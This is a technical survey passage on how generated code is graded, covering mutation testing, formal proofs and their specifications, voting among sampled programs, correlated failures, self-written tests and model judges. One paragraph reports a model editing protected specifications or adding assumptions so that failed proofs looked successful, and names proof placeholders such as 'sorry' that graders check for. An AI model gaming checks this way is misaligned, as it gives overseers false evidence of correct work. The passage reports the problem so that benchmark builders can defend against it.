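Mutants can show what a set of properties misses. For sorting, four faulty versions give this result:

| Faulty version | Output is in order | Same elements | Shuffling the input doesn't change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Returns the input unchanged | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Drops repeated elements | Missed | Caught | Missed |
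| Sorts in descending order | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The last column is a metamorphic relation, which catches one of the four versions. The two properties catch two each, and together they catch all four. When a mutant survives because no property forbids what it does, more random inputs won't help, so the builder has to add a property.

Making mutants requires a correct program, which the builder may not have. The builder can instead work out the right answers for a few inputs by hand, alter those answers, and check whether the properties reject the altered ones.

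The share of mutants caught can also mislead, because it doesn't measure false rejections. In the July 2026 study, tests written with only the reminder caught 141 of 147 mutants, slightly more than the 138 caught by tests written from the rules. For a function that prints a duration, the reminder-only tests caught all 18 mutants, but they also rejected the correct program because they expected "1h 0m 0s" where the specification required "1h". Properties therefore also need to be tested on correct answers, including unusual ones.

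### What a proof guarantees

A formal specification states the rules in logic. It has a precondition *P*(*x*) and a postcondition *Q*(*x*, *y*), which says if *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. To prove a candidate *c* correct is to prove

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, c(x))$$

In words, the candidate's output is acceptable for every allowed input.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, introduced a benchmark of 189 such tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In one example, a function removes the element at index *k* from an array *s*, counting from zero. The precondition is that *k* is less than the length of *s*. The postcondition says three things about the result *r*:

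- *r* has one element fewer than *s*;
- *r*[*i*] = *s*[*i*] for every *i* below *k*;
- *r*[*i*] = *s*[*i* + 1] for every *i* from *k* to the end of *r*.

A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. In Lean, the proof spells out its steps. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust code, an automatic solver does much of the work and needs only hints. If the checker accepts the proof, the candidate meets the postcondition on every allowed input, including inputs nobody thought to test.

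A proof checker only has to check a proof that the solver supplies, so undecidability isn't an obstacle. However, a correct candidate without a proof fails. A proof may not be feasible for one HumanEval problem, which asks for the *n*th prime Fibonacci number. To prove that the program always finishes, the solver would have to show that there are infinitely many such numbers. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that no proof of this was known.

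A proof covers only what the theorem states. A sorting function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one can be proved correct, but it is far too slow even for a list of 20 elements. A proof about integers of unlimited size may not hold after the code is translated into a language where large integers overflow. The candidate can also do anything on inputs that don't meet the precondition.

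The grader must also check that the candidate proved the right theorem. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and `assume(false)` has a similar effect in Verus. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, search for such tricks and prevent the model from editing the specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that the model Kimi K2.5 often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these changes turned failures into apparent successes. The researchers then added a check that restored the original text.

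### Proving the wrong thing

If the formal specification of sorting said only that the output must be in order, a proof checker would certify the function that always returns an empty list. The proof would be valid for every input. A formal specification can be wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | A wrong candidate can pass | Two numbers should have no common factor, but the postcondition only forbids both being even, so it accepts 3 and 6 |
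| Postcondition too strong | A right candidate can fail | The task accepts any position of the largest number, but the postcondition requires the first |
| Precondition too strict | A wrong candidate can pass | *k* must be less than the length minus one, so removing the last element can go wrong |
| Precondition too loose | A right candidate can fail | The task promises that all but one of the rectangles share a point, but the precondition omits this |

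The first and last examples come from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models turn contest problems into formal specifications. Weak postconditions are the most dangerous fault because a wrong program can satisfy them and appear to be proven correct. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the Dafny verifier accepted programs whose model-written postconditions were too weak, and only tests revealed the problem.

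A specification therefore needs tests of its own. The builder collects pairs of inputs and outputs, some right and some wrong, and runs the postcondition on each pair. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) measures the share of right pairs that a postcondition accepts and the share of wrong pairs that it rejects, but cautions that good results on a finite set don't show that the postcondition captures the prose. *VeriContest* (2026) aims for ten wrong outputs for every right one, most of them made by altering programs or outputs. For one task, finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, the original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

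In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong outputs that were harder to reject. They had several models write specifications for the VERINA tasks, then had a stronger model write wrong programs that those specifications would accept. The outputs of these programs became new tests. With about 83 times as many tests, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 68.8 to 44.4 percent at writing specifications and from 96.8 to 86.2 percent at writing code.

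Some of the first drop may be false rejections. Bai and colleagues describe a procedure that counts an output as wrong if it differs from that of the benchmark's reference program. When a task allows several answers, a good specification that accepts all of them would fail.

### Scores on verified code

The three main benchmarks of verified code set different tasks. In VERINA, a model may have to write code, a specification or a proof, separately or in combination. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues supplies a formal specification, and the model writes a program and its proof, a task they named "vericoding". In CLEVER, the model must write a specification from the prose description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write a program, and prove that the program satisfies the hidden specification.

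| Benchmark | How the grader judges a generated specification | First scores (2025) | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | By proof against a reference specification if possible, otherwise by tests | 4.9% of proofs | 100% of proofs, May 2026 |
| CLEVER | By a proof of equivalence to a reference specification | 1 of 161 tasks | Up to 59 of 161 tasks, 2026 |
| Vericoding | It doesn't ask for one | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean | – |

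In the vericoding figures, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models solved 67.5 percent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a small sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model proved something other than what the task's author intended.

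VERINA's proof scores rose quickly. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, announced that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, had proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) reports 100 percent for the company's own prover. That figure may include some disproofs, since the same report lists Aristotle's result as 96.8 percent, which counts them.

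The 23 disproofs show that tests had missed faults in the benchmark itself. Each one disproves the claim that a VERINA reference program satisfies its reference specification, although both had passed tests that ran every line of the program. In an example from Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, a function has to return the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. The postcondition requires tied numbers to appear in the order in which they first occur. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the program's output violates this requirement.

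Harmonic blames the algorithm in one passage and the postcondition in another. The disproof shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification, so it can't establish which of the two is wrong.

### When the reference is a specification

A grader can't judge a generated specification by comparing its text with a reference, because, as *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) points out, people can write the same property in many equivalent ways. VERINA and CLEVER compare meanings instead. Ye and colleagues check two conditions for a generated postcondition *Q′* against the reference *Q*. It is sound if it accepts only outputs that *Q* accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them:

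$$P(x) \wedge Q'(x,y) \Rightarrow Q(x,y) \qquad\qquad P(x) \wedge Q(x,y) \Rightarrow Q'(x,y)$$

Both conditions must hold for all *x* and *y*. The grader first tries to prove each condition. This rarely succeeds, so it usually tests the condition instead and reports that it "might hold" if the tests find no counterexample.

CLEVER accepts only a proof, so a wrong program can't get through by happening to pass a few tests. But the result still depends on one author's version of the task, just as it does when a grader compares a program with a reference implementation. Sosso and colleagues audited the benchmark with three coding agents and found faults in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted them all.

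Annotators wrote the references carefully, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's, or about 107 hours in total. In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" where the rule needs "if". For example, the rule "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version, because it is false for the empty list whatever the program returns.

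For another 13 tasks, the reference was sound and Claude Opus 4.6's specifications were reasonable readings of the prose, but none of them matched the reference. The differences were mostly in edge cases, such as the unconnected nodes in the shortest-path task. Over several runs, Claude wrote specifications that were valid readings of 159 of the 161 task statements, according to its own judgement and an inspection by the researchers, but it could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference.

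When the instructions included guidance and examples, the number of valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. The researchers then asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 tasks still unmatched. It wrote 290, of which 15 matched the reference.

Wrong programs can also pass when the reference specification is faulty. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 tasks that had a faulty specification or helper definition. It succeeded more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

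The equivalence test has a gap of its own. Let *A*(*f*, *x*) mean that program *f* meets the generated specification on input *x*, and *B*(*f*, *x*) that it meets the reference. CLEVER asks for a proof of

$$\forall f.\;\big[(\forall x.\,A(f,x)) \Leftrightarrow (\forall x.\,B(f,x))\big]$$

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every *f*, so the theorem holds however different the specifications are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring *A* and *B* to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification.

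They also recommend adding detail to the prose, before comparing specifications, until it has only one reading. That makes the comparison fair, but someone still has to decide what the program should do in each unclear case.

For some tasks, the full specification is practically a program. HumanEval's problem 162 asks for the MD5 checksum of a text, a number computed from the text in a fixed series of steps. Thakur and colleagues point out that a formal specification would have to describe those same steps. They left the problem out because they couldn't find a popular hashing library for Lean. A grader that used such a specification would in effect compare the candidate with a reference implementation.

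## Without a reference: comparing generated programs and generated tests

Without a reference or a checkable specification, a builder can ask a language model for many programs, run them all on the same inputs and trust the largest group whose outputs match. This is the old idea of a pseudo-oracle with a vote added. The method works if correct programs give the same outputs and wrong programs go wrong in different ways. *UCoder* (2025) states this assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

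In *Semantic Voting* (2026), the grader runs each program on each input for up to five seconds and records the value it returns, the type of exception it raises, or a timeout. Two programs belong to the same group only if all their records match, so a single unusual input can split a group of correct programs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) avoids this by comparing the programs in pairs and choosing the one that agrees most often with the others.

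If the largest group of candidates is wrong, a method that picks one program from it returns one wrong answer. A grader that passes every candidate matching that group can make more errors, because it passes every program that shares the group's mistake and fails the correct ones.

### Scoring programs and tests together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CODET*, had the model write tests as well as programs. Later methods still build on theirs, which has four steps:

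1. The model writes many programs for the task, for example 100 for each HumanEval problem.
2. The same model writes tests, each with an input and an expected output. Nobody checks the expected outputs.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test, and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests in one group.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

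In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Three of the model's five tests are right (0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4) and two are wrong (1 gives 2 and 3 gives 6). Two correct programs each pass the three right tests, so their group scores 6. A program that doubles the number passes four tests, including both wrong ones, but it is the only program in its group, so the group scores 4.

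With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first choice from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. Grouping the programs by their outputs alone reached 55.1 percent, so the tests added evidence even though some were wrong. CodeT assumes that two incorrect programs rarely pass the same tests by chance.

### Six programs with one mistake

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers. For a list of even length, this is the mean of the two middle numbers once the list is in order. A model writes ten programs. Three are correct, six return the higher of the two middle numbers, and one forgets to sort the list. The model also writes four tests:

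```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3      # wrong
```

| Programs | Output for `[3, 1, 2]` | Output for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 return the higher middle number | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 doesn't sort | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The six wrong programs win the vote on outputs and also get the highest CodeT score. They still win by 12 to 9 after the wrong test is removed. Suppose all the tests are right, and *a* of them miss the mistake while *b* expose it. The correct group then scores 3(*a* + *b*) and the wrong group scores 6*a*. The correct programs win only if *b* is greater than *a*, so more than half of the tests must use a list that exposes the mistake. A model that didn't account for such lists in its programs may well leave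 them out of its tests too.

Giving more weight to reliable programs sometimes helps. An example in *ExeCRE* (2026) has two kinds of bug. The first two inputs expose one kind each, and the majority is right both times. The third exposes both, and four wrong programs give the same output. A method that estimates each program's reliability from all the inputs can give those four less weight. This method would not help with the median, because the six wrong programs are in the majority on every input.

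Agreement is still useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), programs from four models behaved identically on 147 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The shared answer passed the benchmark's tests on 95.2 percent of these problems, compared with 52.9 percent for the most common answer on the other 17. Overall, the most common answer was wrong on 15 problems, and all four models had agreed on seven of them. A person reviewing only the problems where the models disagreed would have missed those seven.

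### Estimating error from disagreement

Valentin and colleagues use disagreement to estimate how often a model is wrong on a task. Draw two programs *c*₁ and *c*₂ independently from the model, and draw an input *X* at random. The *incoherence* *I* is the probability that the two programs return different outputs, and the error *E* is the probability that one program differs from the intended function *f*:

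$$I = P\big(c_1(X) \ne c_2(X)\big) \qquad\qquad E = P\big(c_1(X) \ne f(X)\big)$$

Whenever the two programs differ, at least one of them doesn't match *f*. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the two separate probabilities, which gives

$$I \le 2E, \quad\text{or}\quad E \ge I/2$$

Estimating *I* doesn't require knowing *f*. For the ten median programs and the input `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, two random draws give different outputs with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. The error on this input must therefore be at least half that, or 27 percent. The actual error is 70 percent, because the bound doesn't account for mistakes that programs share. If all ten programs made the same mistake, the incoherence and the bound would both be zero.

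Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Incoherence revealed a problem in 66 percent of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors, and in 69 percent of such tasks on MBPP. On MBPP tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19 percent, compared with 30 percent over all tasks.

Sampling more programs from GPT-4o identified more of the tasks with errors but cost more. On MBPP, sampling two programs per task identified 40 percent of the tasks with errors and cost $1.76 in total. Sampling ten identified 72 percent for $8.81, and sampling fifty identified 81 percent for $43.95. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes a model's output more varied, had a similar effect for almost no extra money.

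Valentin and colleagues then ranked the models by the share of tasks with no observed incoherence, and again by the share with no observed error against the reference. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that evaluation without references can reliably replace evaluation with them. That may hold for models sampled in the same way, but a developer could improve a model's apparent rank by making its output less varied, because a model that made the same mistake every time would show no incoherence.

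The proof also requires each input to have a single right output, so it fails for the largest-number task. If half of a model's programs return the first position and half the last, the incoherence on a list with a tie is 0.5, which would imply an error of at least 25 percent even though every program is correct. Voting can fail for the same reason. If two correct shortest-path programs return the same path and two others each return a different, equally short one, three programs with a shared mistake will form the largest group.

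### Programs that fail together

The main objection to these methods is that separately written programs contain many of the same mistakes. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems faced this problem long before language models, because they relied on independent versions of a program to outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and didn't communicate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

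In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual versions of the program were extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million random inputs, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs.

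Most of the faulty programs made a mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Writing the program in another language often didn't prevent the mistake. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

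Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. But one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on 224 contest problems with twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should fail about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* tests together. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, would share 1.2 failures on average. The real programs shared significantly more, especially on extreme inputs. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to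 91 percent. This gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have given.

### Making mistakes less alike

One reply is to vary how the programs are written. Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of five programs that had something in common with groups that mixed at least two alternatives:

| What varies | Share of the possible gain if all the same | Share if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
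| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models to generate the programs matters most, because programs from one model can all contain the same mistake. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), three programs from Qwen3-8B all omitted the last element from a count, so their agreement made a wrong answer look certain. The paper finds that other models often don't make the same mistakes.

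It is less clear whether this will remain true as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses multiple-choice questions, finds that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures on code.

Another approach is to change the problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program must replace the question marks in one string so that the letters of another appear in it in order. For `??` and `a`, both `aa` and `ab` are right. GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7 percent of the time. Its most common wrong program appeared 23 percent of the time, so a vote would select it.

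Dai and colleagues ask the model for two other programs, one that lists every valid answer and one that works backwards from an answer to the strings that could have led to it. The two programs need different algorithms, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistakes. If they are consistent, the list of valid answers is used to check the original candidates. In this example, the check identified the rare correct program. Across three models, the method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16 percent over alternatives such as generated tests.

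Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, predict a test's expected output in two ways. They run generated code on the input, and they have the model write pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and follow it step by step. Then they take a vote over all the results. Running code gives the exact result of that code, including the effects of any bugs, while a model that follows pseudocode avoids small coding mistakes but can make errors in long calculations. With GPT-4 Turbo, the combined vote predicted 81.1 percent of outputs correctly, compared with 75.5 percent for a vote over generated code alone.

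The difference matters more when these outputs serve as tests. Han and colleagues used them to choose among programs written by Llama 3.1 8B for 554 easy contest problems:

| Source of the expected outputs | Chosen program is correct |
|---|---|
| No tests, random choice | 33.9% |
| Generated code | 48.6% |
| The model's direct prediction, as in CodeT | 54.2% |
| Pseudocode | 55.9% |
| Code and pseudocode (DuET) | 57.4% |

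Tests based on generated code did worse than direct prediction. Han and colleagues suggest that such tests add little when most candidates are right and mislead when most are wrong. In the median example, a vote among the ten programs would set the expected output for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` to 3.

### Predicting behaviour instead of outputs

Programs may also agree on a wrong answer because the model misread the task. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which a player may erase the number at position *i* if it isn't divisible by *i* + 1. The program must decide whether the player can erase the whole list. The task doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers shift to fill the gap left by an erased number. For `[1, 3]`, the answer is yes if they shift and no if they keep their original positions. The task's two examples, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[7, 7]`, don't settle the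 question, because the answer is yes under both readings.

BeSpec has the model turn the statement into numbered rules and predict behaviours that a correct program should show, such as "a list with no erasable number gives 'no'". Each prediction becomes a small executable check, which is often easier to write than a full expected output. BeSpec then runs up to 20 candidate programs on the same inputs. If some break a prediction, it determines whether the predicted behaviour is required and whether the fault lies in the rules or the code. It rewrites faulty rules, generates new programs from them and repeats the process up to three times.

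This raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate over six sets of contest tests to 70.6 percent, compared with 64.6 percent for the best of nine other methods and 50.7 percent for a plain prompt. It used about 105,000 tokens per problem, roughly 30 times as many as the plain prompt. Across three models, 1,063 failures remained, and a model judge attributed only 37 of them to poor rules.

When the given examples don't settle a disputed prediction, though, BeSpec first checks whether the candidates that pass those examples agree, so a misreading that most of them share can survive. Showing the disputed input to the task's author would be safer for a grader.

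### Tests written after faulty code

A model that has seen a faulty program is likely to write tests that miss the fault. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked the same models to write tests for them. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference. The models detected 25 percent of the faults when they worked from the task description in a new session, but about 14 percent when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code.

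Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a second check of the tests did not close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could see the code and was asked to verify its work, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but found fewer faults. Coverage didn't explain the difference either. Starting a new session is easy, but even then the tests missed three quarters of the faults.

Inherited faults also lead to false rejections. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 pull requests from three large Python projects and had a model write tests for the changed code. The model saw the faulty version and had up to six turns to revise each test so that it passed, though the researchers also kept tests that still failed. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests passed on the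 faulty code and failed on the correct code, so a grader that used them would reject a correct patch. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent of the tests exposed the fault.

A test that fails on faulty code may still expect the wrong result. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) gave two older models inputs that trigger real Java bugs and asked them to write the missing assertions. When the models could see the whole class, 70.8 percent of their attempts failed on the faulty code, but only 53.6 percent also passed on the corrected code.

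### Passing one's own tests

Some builders of training data keep a generated program if it passes tests that the model wrote along with it. In October 2026, Usami, Hara and colleagues audited this practice on two sets of 32 HumanEval+ tasks (*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, 2026). Two models wrote four programs per task, each with at least three tests. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests on all the programs, including those that had failed the model's tests.

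| Model and task set | Kept, of 128 | Kept but failed the benchmark | Rejected but passed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, first | 80 | 4 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 100 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, second | 83 | 4 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b, second | 107 | 9 | 14 |

Overall, 6 percent of the programs that the screen kept were wrong by the benchmark's standard, and the screen rejected 24 percent of the correct programs. Many of these rejections had nothing to do with the programs' behaviour. Some tests tried to import the function from a separate module, but the prompt gave no name or location for it. When Usami and colleagues supplied the missing module, the screen kept 34 more correct programs and one more wrong one, and the share of correct programs it rejected fell to 17 percent.

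Those extra programs may make no difference if the aim is to return one program per task. Usami and colleagues got the same results with and without the missing module when they returned the first program that the screen kept for each task. But a grader has to give every candidate a verdict, so each correct program that a faulty test rejects is a grading error.

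## Judging code with a language model

A grader can also ask a language model whether the candidate is correct. A model judge doesn't need tests, so it can grade code that nobody knows how to test. ICE-Score, an early example that Terry Yue Zhuo introduced in 2023, gave a GPT model the task, the candidate and, optionally, a reference, and asked it for a score from 0 to 4.

Later judges often get more to work with:

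| What the judge gets besides the task and candidate | What it can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What the code appears to do | It mispredicts how the code behaves |
| A reference | What the task's author had in mind | It treats the author's choices as requirements |
| Test results | Whether the candidate passes those tests | The tests are wrong or incomplete |
| A running environment | Anything it thinks of trying | It doesn't try the right thing |

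A model can also judge the tests instead of the candidate, as in the audits of SWE-Bench Pro.

### One verdict or a list of criteria

The judge can return one overall verdict or answer a list of yes-or-no questions. For the shortest-path task, the list could be:

- Does the path start and end at the right nodes?
- Does every step follow an existing link?
- Is the path as short as possible?
- Does the function leave the graph unchanged?

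A list of questions shows which requirement the candidate failed, and a person can check the list before grading starts. Here, the last question is worth rechecking because the task statement doesn't mention changing the graph.

The builder also has to decide how to combine the answers. A program that returns the longest path can satisfy three of the four criteria, so it would score 75 percent if all criteria counted equally. One solution is to make some criteria compulsory. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that caps the total score if the most important category scores poorly.

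The choice of criterion can affect the verdicts more than the choice of model does. *RXSynth* (2026) is a collection of Java methods with bugs that raise exceptions, each paired with a repair. When the question was whether the whole method was free of exceptions, GPT-5.5 accepted 32.4 percent of a sample and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 64.7 percent. Two human annotators were almost as far apart, at 28.2 and 57.1 percent. When the question was only whether the repair removed the particular exception, GPT-5.5 accepted 86.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.9 percent.

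Models can write the criteria too, but often not well. In *RubricBench* (2026), people had to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. They were right 92 percent of the time with criteria written by people and 61 percent with criteria written by Gemini.

### With and without the gold patch

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, tested whether seeing the gold patch helps a judge or biases it against other solutions. Their benchmark has 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The judge is an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 that works in the same environment as the solver. When the task is to write a fix, the judge gives up to two points for reading the patch and up to two for running it:

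| Points | Reading the patch | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated or fundamentally wrong | A test for the issue fails |
| 1 | Right idea, but incomplete or too broad | Tests for the issue pass, but something else breaks |
| 2 | Correct and complete | Everything passes |

The judge scored submissions with and without the gold patch, in 8,678 paired trials across all kinds of task. Guan and colleagues then set the pass mark at half the points and compared the verdicts with those of the benchmark's test script. For the tasks that asked for a fix, the error rates were:

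| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| With the gold patch | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Without it | 14.3% | 0.2% |

They conclude that the gold patch makes the judge more accurate without making it reject valid alternatives. Almost all of the difference came from reading the code, since the scores for running it barely changed.

The gold patch helped the judge recognise a valid solution to django-16877, a task to add a filter called `escapeseq`. With the patch, the judge identified the candidate's logic as equivalent to the reference and gave it four points out of four. Without the patch, it gave one point, partly because of unresolved merge conflicts in a test file, which didn't affect the filter.

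### A test script as the truth

The test script had failed that candidate, so in the table of errors the judge that recognised the solution as valid is counted as making a false acceptance, and the judge that marked it down is counted as correct. If the tests demand something that only the gold patch does, a judge with the same bias towards the gold patch will look accurate.

The scoring rule also makes false rejections unlikely. A patch that passes all the tests gets two points for running, which is half the total. Even if the judge thinks the fix is incomplete, the patch gets a third point for reading and passes. A false rejection rate of 0.3 percent is therefore weak evidence that the judge is fair to unfamiliar solutions.

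In the paper, people reviewed 93 fixes on which the script and the judge disagreed. They sided with the judge 94.6 percent of the time and with the script 2.2 percent, which is a reason to distrust the script. If they were right, many of the "false" acceptances were correct. However, the reviewers saw the gold patch and the judge's reasoning before deciding, and both may have influenced them.

Guan and colleagues also compared scores at different levels of quality. The judge without the gold patch scored furthest above the judge with it, by 13.6 points out of 100, on submissions that the judge with the patch had given between half and three quarters of the marks. They interpret this as the judge without the patch overrating partial fixes, but a valid alternative that lost a point for differing from the gold patch would fall in the same range.

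The risk is greater in the benchmark's longest task, where the solver also sets up the environment and writes the tests. The scoring guide for that task gives full marks only to code that is "highly aligned with gold direction". Code scores were 18.4 points higher when the judge couldn't see the gold patch, and some of that gap may come from this instruction. A fairer experiment would give both judges patches that differ from the gold patch but that people have independently confirmed to be valid.

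### When the reference becomes the requirement

A study at Google came closer to that experiment and found that a reference can mislead. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, collected 115 patches for 48 bugs. All of the patches passed the test that had revealed the bug, but three engineers judged only 44 of them valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the patches in several ways. In one, it saw the accepted fix. In two others, it had a list of requirements that a model had drafted from the fix, either as drafted or after two engineers had reviewed it. The published rates correspond to these counts:

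| What the judge had | Valid patches rejected, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted fix | 7 | 29 |
| Draft requirements | 15 | 19 |
| Edited requirements | 3 | 22 |

The draft requirements led the judge to reject a third of the valid patches. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. They removed unnecessary demands, such as keeping the change as small as possible, from 31 drafts, and details that only the accepted fix would satisfy from 10.

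The comparison favours the edited requirements, because the engineers used the same lists when they decided which patches were valid. The edited lists can still be too specific. The paper's example requires a particular C++ technique for initializing a variable, although other techniques could fix the bug too. Every version of the judge depended on the accepted fix in some way, so the study doesn't show how well a judge would work without one.

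Instructions about how to use a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts, which included a reference but gave little guidance on using it, improved judges only modestly, and that its own prompts worked better. One of them tells the judge to pick the answer more similar to the reference. For code, that instruction would bring back the problems of grading by text similarity. It would be safer to present the reference as one valid solution and to make the judge name the requirement that a rejected candidate violates.

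A judge may not follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave models grading answers to factual questions a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and they often ignored it. If code judges do the same, that could help when the reference has a bug, but not when the reference follows a project's unusual rule.

Without a reference, the judge can solve the task itself and compare the candidate with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that this makes judges better at spotting wrong answers, but a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject correct ones. The method therefore suits tasks that the judge can solve reliably.

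### Web pages and other tasks with many right answers

Two good web pages for the same request can have different layouts, colours and code, so one reference page is a poor standard. A judge can instead check each page against criteria. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai et al., 2026) asked models to recreate a web page from a video. For each video, the judge answers 32 to 248 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a button exists or whether hovering over it starts an animation. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

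The judge's preferences between pages matched those of design experts in 96 percent of cases. This was the best result, from one model, Kimi K2.5, on 50 examples:

| What the judge saw | Average agreement with criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Video of the page only | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| Code and video | 86.7% | 64.0% |

Each figure is the average of three models. The sample had only 50 examples, so even the 96 percent could plausibly be 87 percent in a larger one. Judges that saw only the code sometimes gave high scores to pages that came out blank.

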